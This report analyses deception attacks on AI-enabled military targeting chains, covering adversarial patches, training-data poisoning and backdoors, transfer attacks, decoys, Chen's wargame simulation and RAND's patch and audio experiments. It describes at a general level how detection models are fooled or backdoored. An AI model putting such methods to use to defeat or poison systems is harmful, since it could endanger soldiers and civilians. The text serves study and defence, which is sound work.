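# Deception attacks on AI-enabled weapons chains: sensing, classification, tracking and engagement

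## How an AI-enabled weapons chain works and where it can be deceived

A weapons chain, which soldiers usually call a kill chain, is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. Machine learning, meaning software that gets its rules from examples rather than from a programmer, now performs part of every stage. It finds vehicles in drone video, labels them, tracks them as they move and, on some drones, steers the weapon through the last part of its flight. A deception attack deliberately changes what the system senses or learns from, to make it reach a false conclusion. The attacker might use an inflatable tank, a counterfeit satellite-navigation signal, or a printed pattern designed to make an image-recognition model fail to detect the truck underneath it.

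### Six steps, four stages

American airmen split the chain into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The phrase dates from October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force chief of staff, predicted that early in the 21st century it would be possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

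The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines the six steps by what a staff has to achieve. A description of the machinery can divide the same process into four stages by the kind of work involved: sensing (collecting raw signals), classification (deciding what a detected object is), tracking (linking detections over time into the path of one object) and engagement (choosing a target and weapon, firing, guiding the weapon and assessing the result).

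| Step | What the step has to produce | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find | A detection that merits a closer look | Sensing |
| Fix | A positive identification, and a position good enough to attack | Classification |
| Track | An unbroken track, with the identification refined along the way | Tracking |
| Target | A desired effect, a weapon, checks against restrictions, and approval | Engagement |
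| Engage | Confirmation that the target is hostile, an order, and the attack | Engagement |
| Assess | A judgement on whether the attack worked | Engagement |

Identification does not correspond to a single step, because it begins in the fix step, continues during tracking and comes up again just before the order to fire. The U.S. Air Force divides it into levels, establishing first whether an object is friend, foe or neutral, then what type of platform it is and, where possible, what it intends. Italy, in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), also puts positive identification in the fix step, but only for dynamic targeting. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up after the staff has issued the day's plan, and it may leave only minutes for the whole sequence. Deliberate targeting is normally planned 72 to 96 hours ahead.

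### One vehicle through the chain

A hypothetical missile launcher on a truck chassis is parked at the edge of a wood. Sensing starts when commanders set priorities and staff decide where the sensors go. A drone then films the wood, or a satellite images it with synthetic aperture radar, which builds detailed pictures by day or night and through cloud. The output is an array of pixels or radar returns with a time and a position attached. For drone footage, the position depends on the drone's own navigation, so a navigation error will put a correctly recognised launcher in the wrong place.

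A detector goes over each image and outputs a list of boxes. Each box has coordinates, a label and a confidence score. The box answers to sensing and the label to classification, although one network often produces both. A classifier in the strict sense takes a single cropped image and returns one score for every class it knows. The usual way to get these scores is to turn the network's raw outputs *z* into shares that add up to one:

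p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j)

Suppose the raw outputs are 2 for "launcher", 1 for "cargo truck" and 0 for "tractor". The shares are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the system reports a launcher with a confidence of 0.67. If something about the vehicle's appearance raises the raw output for "cargo truck" from 1 to 2.5, the shares become 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05, and the system reports a cargo truck instead.

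The model's score compares only the classes on its list, so even a haystack gets shares for launcher, truck and tractor that add up to one. (An input unlike the training examples is called "out of distribution".) A score of 0.9 can't be taken to mean that the label is right nine times in ten unless someone has checked scores against the truth in similar conditions. Someone also has to choose the threshold above which a detection counts. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, such as tractors labelled as launchers, but misses more real launchers.

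In the fix step, an analyst would normally want more than one score. Staff can point more sensors at the wood and combine the readings. If that means taking a drone off another task, the operations staff or the air commander decides whether to do it.

Tracking begins when the launcher drives off. A tracker receives the boxes from successive frames, predicts where the launcher should be in the next frame, matches the prediction to the nearest plausible detection and corrects its estimate. It outputs a track, which consists of an identity number with a position, a velocity and usually a measure of uncertainty. When the launcher passes behind trees, the tracker relies on prediction alone for a while and then drops the track. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, staff who lose a track may have to return to the fix step, or even to the find step.

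Engagement begins with a target that has been identified, located and prioritised. In the target step, staff check it against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, estimate the harm to civilians, match a weapon to it and obtain approval. Planned campaigns involve more people in this step, including a "weaponeer" who pairs targets with munitions and a lawyer who advises the commander, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). The order then goes to whoever operates the weapon. Authority to give the order can be delegated to an aircrew or, for sensitive targets, held above the joint force commander. A weapon with its own camera and guidance model repeats detection and tracking during its final approach. After the attack, sensors observe the site again and someone decides whether to recommend another attack.

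The steps can also merge. When the aircraft that spots the launcher is armed, the find and fix steps happen almost together, and the target and engage steps may proceed without lengthy approval.

### What an attacker can aim at

An adversary can try to hide a real target from this chain, so that the system misses a launcher or classifies it as a cargo truck (a false negative), or to create a false target, so that a dummy or a farm vehicle enters the chain as a launcher (a false positive). A hidden launcher survives and fires, whereas a false one uses up a missile and may get bystanders killed. An adversary can also combine the two. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, argue that an adversary who has learned a classifier's weak regions can flood it with false positives while making the dangerous items harder to detect. They were writing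 about network intrusion detection software and gave no measurements, but a crew facing forty reported launchers, three of them real, would have the same problem.

An attacker can target the signal reaching the sensor, the trained model, the training data or the operator. Attacks on the signal include spoofing, which means sending a sensor a counterfeit signal that passes for a real one, and decoys, which are objects or emitters that imitate a real target. Attacks on the trained model use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by calculation so that the model gets them wrong. The sensor may be working perfectly, and a person looking at the same picture might well see the launcher. Attacks on the training data, known as poisoning, happen much earlier. They corrupt the examples from which the model learns and can plant a backdoor, a hidden response that stays inactive until a chosen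 trigger appears in front of the camera. Operators can also be deceived. After enough false alarms, a crew may ignore true ones, and a believable false target can get past a reviewer who has stopped checking, a habit known as automation bias.

How an attack is delivered matters about as much as which point in the chain it targets. A digital attack changes the data after the sensor has collected it, pixel by pixel if necessary, and requires access to the computer or the data link. A physical attack changes the scene in front of the sensor, for example with an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern that acts as an adversarial example. The patch needs no network access, but it has to keep working as the drone changes height and angle, in dust and failing light, and through a camera that its maker may never have seen. A success rate from a digital experiment is therefore a poor guide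 to how well a pattern painted on a vehicle will work.

The attacker's options also depend on how much they know about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model and can compute which changes to its input harm its performance most. In a black-box attack, which is the usual situation in war, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. The attacker can instead prepare the deception against an available model and rely on it to work against the target too, which is called transfer. Feldman and colleagues thought military systems were particularly exposed to transfer because there are few large models, many of them are public, and a developer who adapts one to military images retrains only a small part of the network. A flaw that an adversary finds in the public version would therefore probably survive. They expected models developed in secure settings to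 be safer but more expensive. Their argument is plausible, but it does not establish how often a given deception transfers, which an attacker would need to know. An attacker might also obtain the model itself by capturing a drone intact, since the drone may carry its model with it.

DARPA's *SABER* programme aims to build a team that tests the Pentagon's own battlefield AI by attacking it. According to the agency's description of the programme, researchers had confirmed the theoretical risks of poisoning, physical patches and model theft, but usually under far more controlled conditions than a battlefield offers. Nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, it said, and the risks to fielded systems "remain largely unknown". This uncertainty applies to attacks designed for AI, not to decoys or false radio signals, which armies used long before AI existed.

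### What one weak stage does to the whole

A chain with several stages is only as good as their product. As an illustration, with invented numbers, let sensing succeed 90 percent of the time, classification 90, tracking 95 and engagement 90. The chance that a real launcher is found, recognised, followed and hit is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.69

Now let deception cut classification to 0.4 and leave the rest alone:

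0.9 × 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.31

The chain's success rate falls from about 69 percent to about 31 percent, even though three of its four stages work as well as before. Halving any one stage's success rate halves the chain's, so an attacker can target whichever stage is easiest to disrupt.

Multiplying the rates is exact only if each one is the stage's success rate when the earlier stages have succeeded. Rates measured separately, on separate test sets, don't meet this condition. One cause can also harm several stages at once. If the net that confuses the classifier also lowers sensing to 0.6, the overall success rate is about 21 percent, not 31 percent.

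Second chances raise the chain's odds of success. The U.S. Air Force describes targeting as iterative, bi-directional and sometimes parallel, so a failed identification need not end the chain. If each look has a 40 percent chance of identifying the target, two independent looks succeed at least once 64 percent of the time, which brings the whole chain back up to about 49 percent. But a second look by the same model at the same painted pattern is hardly independent and may fail for the same reason, so a different sensor or a person gives a better second chance.

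A false target has to get past every stage of the chain, so each stage should lower the attacker's chance of success. This protection is real only if later stages re-examine the conclusions of earlier ones, and often they just accept them. The American missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 involved no known deception, but it shows how a wrong identification at the start can carry through to a fired weapon. According to Defense One, the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, a fence had separated it years earlier, the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the strike killed 175 people. Klare (2026) notes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it is unclear whether AI played any part. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was the likelier cause.

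### What machines do now, and what people still do

The best-documented American system is the Maven Smart System, command software from the company Palantir. It takes in satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared and intercepted signals. Its vision models detect and classify objects, outlining possible targets in yellow and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, and a recommender proposes a weapon for each target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Klare reports that in the Iran campaign Maven also picked the unit best placed to strike, and that it can process damage reports and issue a new target list within minutes. Software therefore contributes to all four stages. In September 2026 a Pentagon official said more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

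Humans still select the target, at least formally. Defense Department policy requires it, according to Defense One, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the Middle East, said in a March video that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted by DefenseScoop). It is less clear how much of a check this provides. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has said that Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, which would give a lone reviewer 3.6 seconds for each. That is a claimed capacity, not a working rate. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, or about 14 an hour around the clock, and many people could share the reviewing. Still, witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as the time to intervene shrinks (Oliverio,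 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

In Ukraine, the automation is at the other end of the chain, in the weapon. The common arrangement is "target lock", in which a person finds and chooses the target and marks it for the drone's camera, and software then keeps the drone on it even if jamming cuts the link (UNIAN, *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, relaying reporting by Business Insider). Kateryna Bondar, an analyst of military AI, told Breaking Defense (2025) that this covered the last 100 to 1,000 metres of flight. An adversary who tries to deceive the drone before the lock must therefore also fool the operator, but after the lock, if the link is down, only the software has to be fooled.

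Software on the Hornet strike drone detects targets itself, a Ukrainian officer told the news outlet NV. Ukraine has said that in its June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, drones that lost their signal continued along planned routes and their warheads activated automatically on detecting targets. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described weapons that an operator guides to an area, where they search for and identify the target alone. He did not expect the operator to disappear even in the medium term, partly because a navigation error on a long flight could lead such a drone to attack friendly troops or civilians.

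A drone described as "autonomous" in these reports may only be following a pre-programmed route. A Russian security source quoted by Janes said that most of the Ukrainian drones striking inside Russia fly such routes. A painted pattern cannot deceive a drone that only follows a route, because the drone does not try to recognise anything, but false navigation signals might.

It is uncertain whether anyone has attacked people with a weapon that runs the whole chain on its own. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) found that AI was improving particular functions but not delivering full autonomy. However, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) covers an unconfirmed report that drones in a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar killed Russian soldiers without human oversight around mid-2024.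 *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) judges that Russia is moving step by step towards autonomous decisions at the front. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned that machines may be taking the lead in combat decisions by 2027.

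## The view that AI makes weapons easier to deceive

Some military writers expect a weapons chain to be easier to deceive when machine-learning models find, identify and track targets than when people and conventionally programmed software do. They argue that models make mistakes no person would make, that every copy of a model makes the same mistakes, that an attack built against one model often works on another, and that errors made early in the chain carry through to later stages.

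### Mistakes that people do not make

In the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Marcus Comiter explained where these mistakes come from. A model learns to recognise a stop sign by extracting patterns from many pictures of stop signs, such as large areas of red and the shapes of the letters. It has no concept of a sign to fall back on when the sign is dirty or defaced. Given enough examples, the model can outperform a human observer, provided that new pictures resemble the ones it was trained on. An attacker deliberately breaks that condition by adding tape or paint of a kind that the training pictures did not include. Because a finite training set cannot cover the unlimited number of possible alterations, Comiter concludes that the attacker has an inherent advantage. In his main example, from research on self-driving cars, a small piece of tape leads a model to label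 a stop sign as a green light, a mistake no human driver would make.

A dummy tank built to fool a photo interpreter has to resemble a tank, but a pattern built to fool a model can pass for dirt or a bad paint job, so an officer looking at the same scene may not notice anything wrong. Alhajjar's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), an article on threats to NATO missions, adds that the conditions for such failures are so unintuitive that people can't easily predict when one will occur or what the system will do next. Alhajjar also points out that armies most want to send machines where soldiers would be in most danger, which is also where the enemy has the most control over what the sensors see.

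Comiter does not think programmers can patch these weaknesses, since they come from how models learn rather than from errors in the code. Attacks are also hard to tell from ordinary poor performance, because nobody fully understands what a large neural network has learned. He was describing the models of 2019, but *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the same problem in newer targeting software. A model trained in one environment will give confident but wrong answers in another, and neither operators nor current systems reliably detect this.

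This evidence is convincing that the weakness exists, but less convincing that AI is easier to deceive than people are. People also shoot at inflatable tanks, and neither Comiter nor Alhajjar measures how often the same deceptions fool human observers and models. A weapons chain that replaces human errors with machine errors could be deceived more or less often than before.

### One flaw in many copies

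Two drone crews differ in training and experience, so a trick that fools one may not fool the other. Two drones running the same model have no such differences. As an invented illustration, suppose that ten drones pass over a disguised launcher and each has a 30 percent chance of missing it. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. If they all run one model, and the disguise either defeats that model or doesn't, the chance that all ten miss it is 30 percent. The average number of misses is three in both cases, but total failure has become far more likely. (Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because each drone sees the launcher from its own angle and in its own light.)

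The Belfer Center report predicts that the problem will extend beyond copies of a single model. Military image collections are expensive to gather and label, so separate programmes have strong reasons to share them, and the Pentagon had already told Congress that shared data and reusable tools would be part of the foundation of its AI work. An enemy could steal a shared collection and work out patterns to use against every system trained on it, or corrupt the collection and so poison every model trained on it later. Developers may also hand the labelling to non-experts or outside firms, which makes access harder to control. Sharing helps the defender too, since one correction to the collection can benefit every system that depends on it, but drones already in the field stay exposed until someone retrains and reinstalls their models.

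Using different models is only a partial solution because attacks can transfer between them. *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (Fink, 2019) reports that attacks often carry over between models trained for the same task, whatever their architecture or training data. Many defences, by contrast, protect against one specific attack and fail against others. *Hacking AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, likewise found that attack code had spread widely while defences struggled to keep up. If both are right, a second supplier gives an air force only partial protection, though "often" does not specify how frequently attacks transfer.

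Comiter also expects an enemy to hold back a working attack until it matters most, so its first use may be the first sign that it exists. That would be sensible, but this expectation also makes the view hard to test, because its supporters can explain the lack of confirmed attacks on fielded systems by saying that enemies are holding them back.

### Chen's account of the whole chain

Most of the early research on adversarial examples in military settings stopped at detection. Yuwei Chen (2022), in *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, extended the analysis to all six steps of the American kill chain and claimed to be the first to do so. Chen, of the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, starts from speed. The time a chain takes is the sum of the times its steps take:

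T(chain) = T(find) + T(fix) + T(track) + T(target) + T(engage) + T(assess)

Militaries adopt AI to speed up the steps that involve a lot of data, and an enemy who makes that AI unreliable slows those steps down again. In Chen's scheme, the target itself carries the deception, for example as a coating, and the other side's sensors collect it with the rest of their data.

| Step | What AI does there, according to Chen | Effect of the deception | Time taken |
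| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find | Chooses search areas, assigns sensors, nominates possible targets | Poor nominations, and too few sensors for the search | Longer |
| Fix | Combines data, classifies and identifies the target | No reliable identification, so no accurate plan | Longer, possibly without end |
| Track | Very little | None directly, but the sensors pass the deceptive data on to later software | Unchanged |
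| Target | Ranks targets, times the strike, checks constraints, estimates collateral damage | A useless strike order | Longer |
| Engage | Supports evaluation | The attack may not go as planned | Unchanged |
| Assess | Evaluates the result | A wrong judgement on whether the attack worked | Longer |

A delay at the fix step becomes a failure if the target is never identified, because the chain then cannot be completed. Chen thinks an attack during the target step often does even more harm and could disrupt any algorithm used there.

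That last claim is doubtful as it stands. A pattern designed to mislead an image classifier has no particular effect on a program that ranks targets using only labels and coordinates. But the ranking program does receive the classifier's mistake. If the classifier labels the launcher a cargo truck, the ranking program correctly puts a cargo truck near the bottom of the list, and nobody assigns the vehicle a second sensor or a weapon. This version of the argument is stronger than Chen's because it needs only one successful attack. *Adversarial AI Concerns in Air Warfare Platforms* (Singh, 2025) notes that militaries can retrain models on data collected during operations, so an enemy's false examples from one battle could also end up in the next model.

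Chen's formula also captures only delay, because it adds up times. If a model confidently labels a decoy as a launcher, the chain attacks the decoy as quickly as it would a real target. The formula is therefore much better suited to an enemy who hides real targets than to one who creates false ones.

The formula's two unchanged terms, tracking time and engagement time, are also out of date. Singh, a retired Indian air marshal, describes AI models that use satellite images to track objects as well as detect and identify them, and he warns that deceptive patterns of movement could break a track in the gaps between sensors. On Ukraine's target-lock drones, software handles both tracking and the final approach. An updated formula would have to let the tracking and engagement times grow too.

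### A simulated attack on an airfield

Chen then explored the argument in *Command: Modern Operations*, a wargame that simulates air and naval combat. Blue, the attacking side, used an RQ-180 reconnaissance drone to find Red's airfield and sent F-35 fighters to bomb it, with an E-3 early warning aircraft in support. Red had air defences and F-22 fighters.

| Measure | Without deception | With deception |
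| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to detect the target | 1 second | 358 seconds |
| Time to locate it | 1 second | 705 seconds |
| Munitions expended or lost | 6 | 16 |
| Aircraft lost | 0 | 4 |
| Total time | About 6 minutes | About 31 minutes |
| Outcome | Target destroyed | Mission abandoned |

In the first run, the drone found the airfield almost at once and the fighters destroyed the target. In the second, Blue's software did not recognise the building as a target and discarded it. Blue's commander knew from other intelligence that there was a target in the area, so he sent the drone back for closer looks. It finally identified the target from about three nautical miles away, where Red's air defences quickly shot it down. The delay had also let Red work out what Blue intended, and with surprise lost, Blue gave up.

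Chen simulated deception by lowering a number for the target's recognisability, without using a deceptive pattern or a recognition model. Chen set the number to 1 in the first run, and the software gave it a random value between 0.1 and 0.9 in the second. The simulation therefore shows what can happen if deception works, but not whether it works or how often, so Chen's conclusion that the simulation verified a "lethal impact" is too strong.

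The result warrants caution for other reasons too. Chen reports no repeat runs, although a target with a recognisability of 0.9 might have produced a very different battle from one at 0.1. An airfield doesn't move, so a real attacker would probably have its coordinates before the drone took off. A camouflage net or thick smoke could also have justified the same lower number, which more seriously weakens the case that AI is the problem. A companion paper, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples in Wargames* (Chen, 2022), applied the same approach to the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and again concluded that deception would make the mission fail.

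### The view in 2025 and 2026

Recent statements of the view mostly restate these arguments and add little measurement, but they do describe a drawback of the obvious remedy, human review. In a December 2025 essay for The Forge, an Australian military education site, Shaza Arif accepts that keeping a person in the loop is one of the most effective protections. But a commander gains from decision-support software only by using its speed, and a human check gives up some of that speed. In terms of Chen's formula, the check lengthens the chain whether or not the enemy has attempted deception, so an adversary with a reputation for deception could slow the chain without attempting any.

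Singh makes a similar argument, and thinks that a single successful deception would make the deceived side hesitate from then on. He acknowledges that RAND's experiments led it to rate the danger lower than academic research implies, but replies only that air forces can't be complacent about a developing technology.

In the Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day*, two US Army officers advise planners to deceive the enemy's AI as well as the commander who relies on it. They suggest overwhelming the AI with false signals or presenting it with situations that its training data did not cover. Others worry more about tampering before the battle. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the policy institute IAPS, warns of backdoors that could turn targeting software against allied forces. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) urges the United States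 to exploit the same weakness by covertly poisoning its adversaries' datasets. The United States also funds work on defence and testing through DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes.

Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) reports that China's army has gone furthest in building doctrine on the view that AI makes weapons easier to deceive. Chinese military writers call this "counter-AI warfare". They divide an opponent's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and recommend attacking all three at once. The army's troops are learning to alter how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and its commanders practise spotting when their own software is wrong.

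The article's main example is an exercise at the Zhurihe training grounds. The Red commander filled the range with decoy guns and imitations of the signatures of real units. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting selected the false batteries as targets, and Blue revealed its own positions by firing on them. By the time exercise control called a halt, Blue had lost more than half of its fire units. This account relies on the winning commander's explanation of his own ruse, and nothing in it suggests that Red had calculated an attack on Blue's model or knew how the model worked. AI did not protect Blue from decoys, a method much older than AI, but without a matching exercise against human spotters alone, it is unclear whether AI made Blue easier to fool.

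## The view that ordinary deception matters more than attacks made for AI

The decoy guns at Zhurihe fit a second view at least as well as the first. Its supporters accept that an expert can calculate a pattern that makes a model fail. They doubt that an enemy in the field would bother, because paint, nets, dummies, noise and jamming cost less, require no knowledge of the model and also fool human observers.

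Ordinary deception has a long record. War on the Rocks' *Next-Generation Decoys for the Marine Corps* (2024) counts 4,500 decoy vehicles in the fake armoured corps that misled Rommel at El Alamein, and 237 British decoy sites that drew more than 730 bombing raids away from cities. Modern sensors have not ended the practice. Ukraine hid the drones for its June 2025 airfield raid in tractor-trailers (Singer, *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready*, 2025). Attacks made for AI have no comparable public record.

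### Would an attacker bother?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, put this question to their own field. Most papers on defending models assumed the same contest. The attacker receives a randomly drawn image x with the correct label y, and may add a change δ as long as its size stays below a limit ε:

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

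L is the model's error, and the limit roughly represents "too small for a person to notice". Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an unnoticeable change, and found no convincing example. Spammers write their messages from scratch. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or refilm the screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. A subtle change might keep an attack going for longer, but an attacker who couldn't make one would make an obvious change instead.

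Proponents of this view mainly use the example of a stop sign, which papers on self-driving cars often use to explain the danger of stickers calculated to fool a classifier. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down takes no expertise and works in any light and from any angle. They therefore suggest asking whether an attacker with a given goal would choose a machine-learning method over one that uses no machine learning. For example, a launcher crew at the edge of a wood could commission a calculated pattern, but they could also hide the launcher by driving further under the trees.

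This argument concerned civilian systems and involved no experiments, but evidence from computer security is consistent with it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice use simple tactics. A gradient is the calculation that shows which changes to an input harm a model most. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects network intrusions, where there is still no concrete evidence that a real intruder ever used gradients to evade detection. Armies differ from ordinary intruders, though, because a state can spend years on one attack. A successful attack that nobody noticed would also leave no evidence.

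### What knowledge of the model is worth

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments that tested this view at RAND, an American research organisation. In the scenario, Blue uses cameras, synthetic aperture radar (SAR) and intercepted communications to search for a valuable asset that Red is trying to hide. Software sifts the data, and people check only the detections it reports. The team assumed that Red would have to change the physical scene or the transmitted signal, because an enemy already inside Blue's network could do more serious damage than altering pixels.

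The first experiment relaxed that assumption to measure how much Red gains from knowing Blue's model. The team trained a small network to sort 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures into ten classes, such as cars, ships and dogs, and it got 73 percent right. Red then altered the pictures digitally, using its own substitute model when it lacked Blue's.

| What Red knew | Blue's remaining accuracy |
| --- | --- |
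| Everything, including the model's parameters | 8% |
| Training data and architecture (the network's layout) | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |
| Neither, and Red's own training pictures were blurred | 20% |

Guessing at random would get 10 percent. Knowing nothing about the model made Red's attack only ten points less effective, and Zhang and colleagues accept that 18 percent accuracy would still be low enough to disrupt Blue's operations. Their summary nonetheless lists "high knowledge requirements" among the reasons such attacks are hard to carry out, which this experiment hardly supports. They suggest that Red may have succeeded because the pictures are so alike that any substitute model trained on them will resemble Blue's. Military images might be less uniform. But if the second view is right, the main obstacle is probably transferring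 the attack from digital images to a real vehicle.

### A Jeep in the desert

To test that step, the team used a drone to film a Jeep Wrangler driving around a property in the California desert. They used three detectors, one trained on satellite images, one on pictures taken from aircraft and one on low drone footage of a Humvee, and gave Red full knowledge of each. They printed patches on paper, the largest four feet square, then fixed some to the Jeep and laid others along its route. A companion paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), gives the details.

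RAND reports that the patches cut detection to nearly zero when the team inserted them digitally into test images. The measure was mean average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. On the Humvee detector, the large patch cut the score from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern of the same size left it at 0.71, so the calculated pattern mattered. On the detector trained on aircraft pictures, the patch cut the score from 0.45 to zero, but a random pattern also lowered it to 0.27, partly by covering some of the picture.

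"Nearly zero" can mislead, however, because the Humvee detector's recall, the share of real vehicles it found, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector was still finding the Humvee, but it also reported many objects that did not exist. These false detections would be a nuisance for Blue's reviewers, but Red would not have hidden anything.

The printed patches did far worse. According to RAND's report, from about 100 feet up they could confuse a detector into drawing two boxes around parts of the Jeep instead of one around the whole, but above that height they had no effect. In the companion paper, the team reports that it could not find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. The two accounts are compatible if drawing two boxes doesn't count as success, and in neither did a patch hide the Jeep from the detector.

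The most likely cause is scale. In a digital check, shrinking either the patch or the picture around it to 89.5 percent of its size removed the effect completely. One patch that the team had prepared to tolerate scaling from half size to double did no better. RAND concluded that Red would plausibly need patches at least the size of football fields to deceive aircraft at realistic distances, which is too large for anything that moves. It also calculated that a patch that worked in almost every video frame would still leave Blue enough good frames to follow a vehicle.

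The test put the attacker at disadvantages that a real enemy might avoid. The patches worked by attracting false detections to themselves and suppressing detections of neighbouring objects, so Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that a patch on the Jeep's own roof was unlikely to hide the Jeep. The patches designed on satellite images corresponded to an area 48 metres across, but the team printed them about forty times smaller. Most patches were not designed to handle changes in distance or angle, although the method allows for it. The researchers suspect that even a much richer attacker would struggle to make a patch that works in a wide range of conditions, but they call this a conjecture.

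The experimenters also did not put an ordinary camouflage net over the same Jeep. The experiment is good evidence that this calculated attack failed, but it does not show how well the cheaper net would have worked.

### Reflectors and recordings

The radar experiment did use a cheap alternative, though only in simulation. The team trained a detector on radar images of ten types of military vehicle pasted into larger scenes, and it scored 57 percent. Adding the bright echo of a small corner reflector (a metal shape that sends a radar signal straight back) to the vehicles cut the score to 32 percent. Scattering reflectors at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images that included reflectors raised the score back to 56 percent.

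Zhang and colleagues conclude that reflectors are a poor choice for Red because Blue can retrain its detector, and because a bright spot attracts attention and may lead Blue to send a camera. This seems a little too confident, since Blue can retrain only once it knows about the trick and has labelled examples, and they acknowledge elsewhere that missed targets are hard to notice. The detector also learned to see past a reflector in the centre of a vehicle, but that is weak evidence that it could handle other positions or larger reflectors.

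The argument about radar transmitters is stronger. A transmitter that can plant false objects in a SAR image would fool both human analysts and software, so Red has no reason to settle for subtle noise that fools only the software. The same reasoning applies to most ordinary deception, because an attacker whose trick works on both doesn't need to know whether a person or a program is looking.

Only the audio experiment directly compared calculated and ordinary attacks. It used a program that identified speakers in Mandarin recordings from 100 people, and the team altered the recordings in four ways.

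| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
| --- | --- |
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Slowing | 32% |

Slowing the audio and adding static, which anyone can do, disrupted the speaker-identification software more than the calculated attack did. However, the comparison was uneven, because the team used an attack designed to fool transcription software. Against transcription software, that attack succeeded every time in digital tests, but it required full knowledge of its target and stopped working when the team played it into a microphone and sent it by radio.

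RAND was less dismissive of calculated attacks on audio than of those on images. A newer method called FAKEBOB needs no access to a model's internals and had succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time over the air, although such tests typically take place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. A statistical analysis also detected ordinary changes, in the slowed, quiet and static-filled recordings, much more easily than the calculated attack.

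The slowing result also complicates the argument between the two views. According to the report, a small amount of slowing badly hurts the program, but a human listener would not notice it. Because the slowing needed no calculation, the result supports the second view's claim that attackers can do without adversarial examples. It also supports the first view's claim that machines make mistakes people don't. In the desert, the satellite-trained detector often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch.

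### Evidence since 2022

RAND studied only hiding and left decoys for later work. The models it tested were small or publicly available and are now several generations old. The team also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the researchers behind them had picked their best examples, which is a reason to be careful with the newer results too.

Some of those results test the 100-foot limit. *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2024) used a model car with a two-centimetre patch, photographed to imitate the view from a drone at 30 to 60 metres. The detector scored 27.4 against a patch coloured to match its surroundings and 30.8 against an earlier kind, so the colour-matched patch worked slightly better. A model car can reproduce a vehicle's apparent size, but not the haze and vibration of a real flight. *Digital-to-Physical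 Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) tested patches on real civilian vehicles, in sun and shade, filmed from about 40 metres up and by a drone at about 60 metres. Both heights are above RAND's limit but far below the 25,000 feet in RAND's example of a military aircraft.

*Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) also found that, in simulated aerial images, unrestricted patterns were highly effective, but patterns that someone could realistically apply to a vehicle worked less well. Changing the vehicle's shape as well made up most of the difference. Soldiers have long used branches and nets to break up a vehicle's outline, so the more practical version of the calculated attack relies partly on ordinary camouflage.

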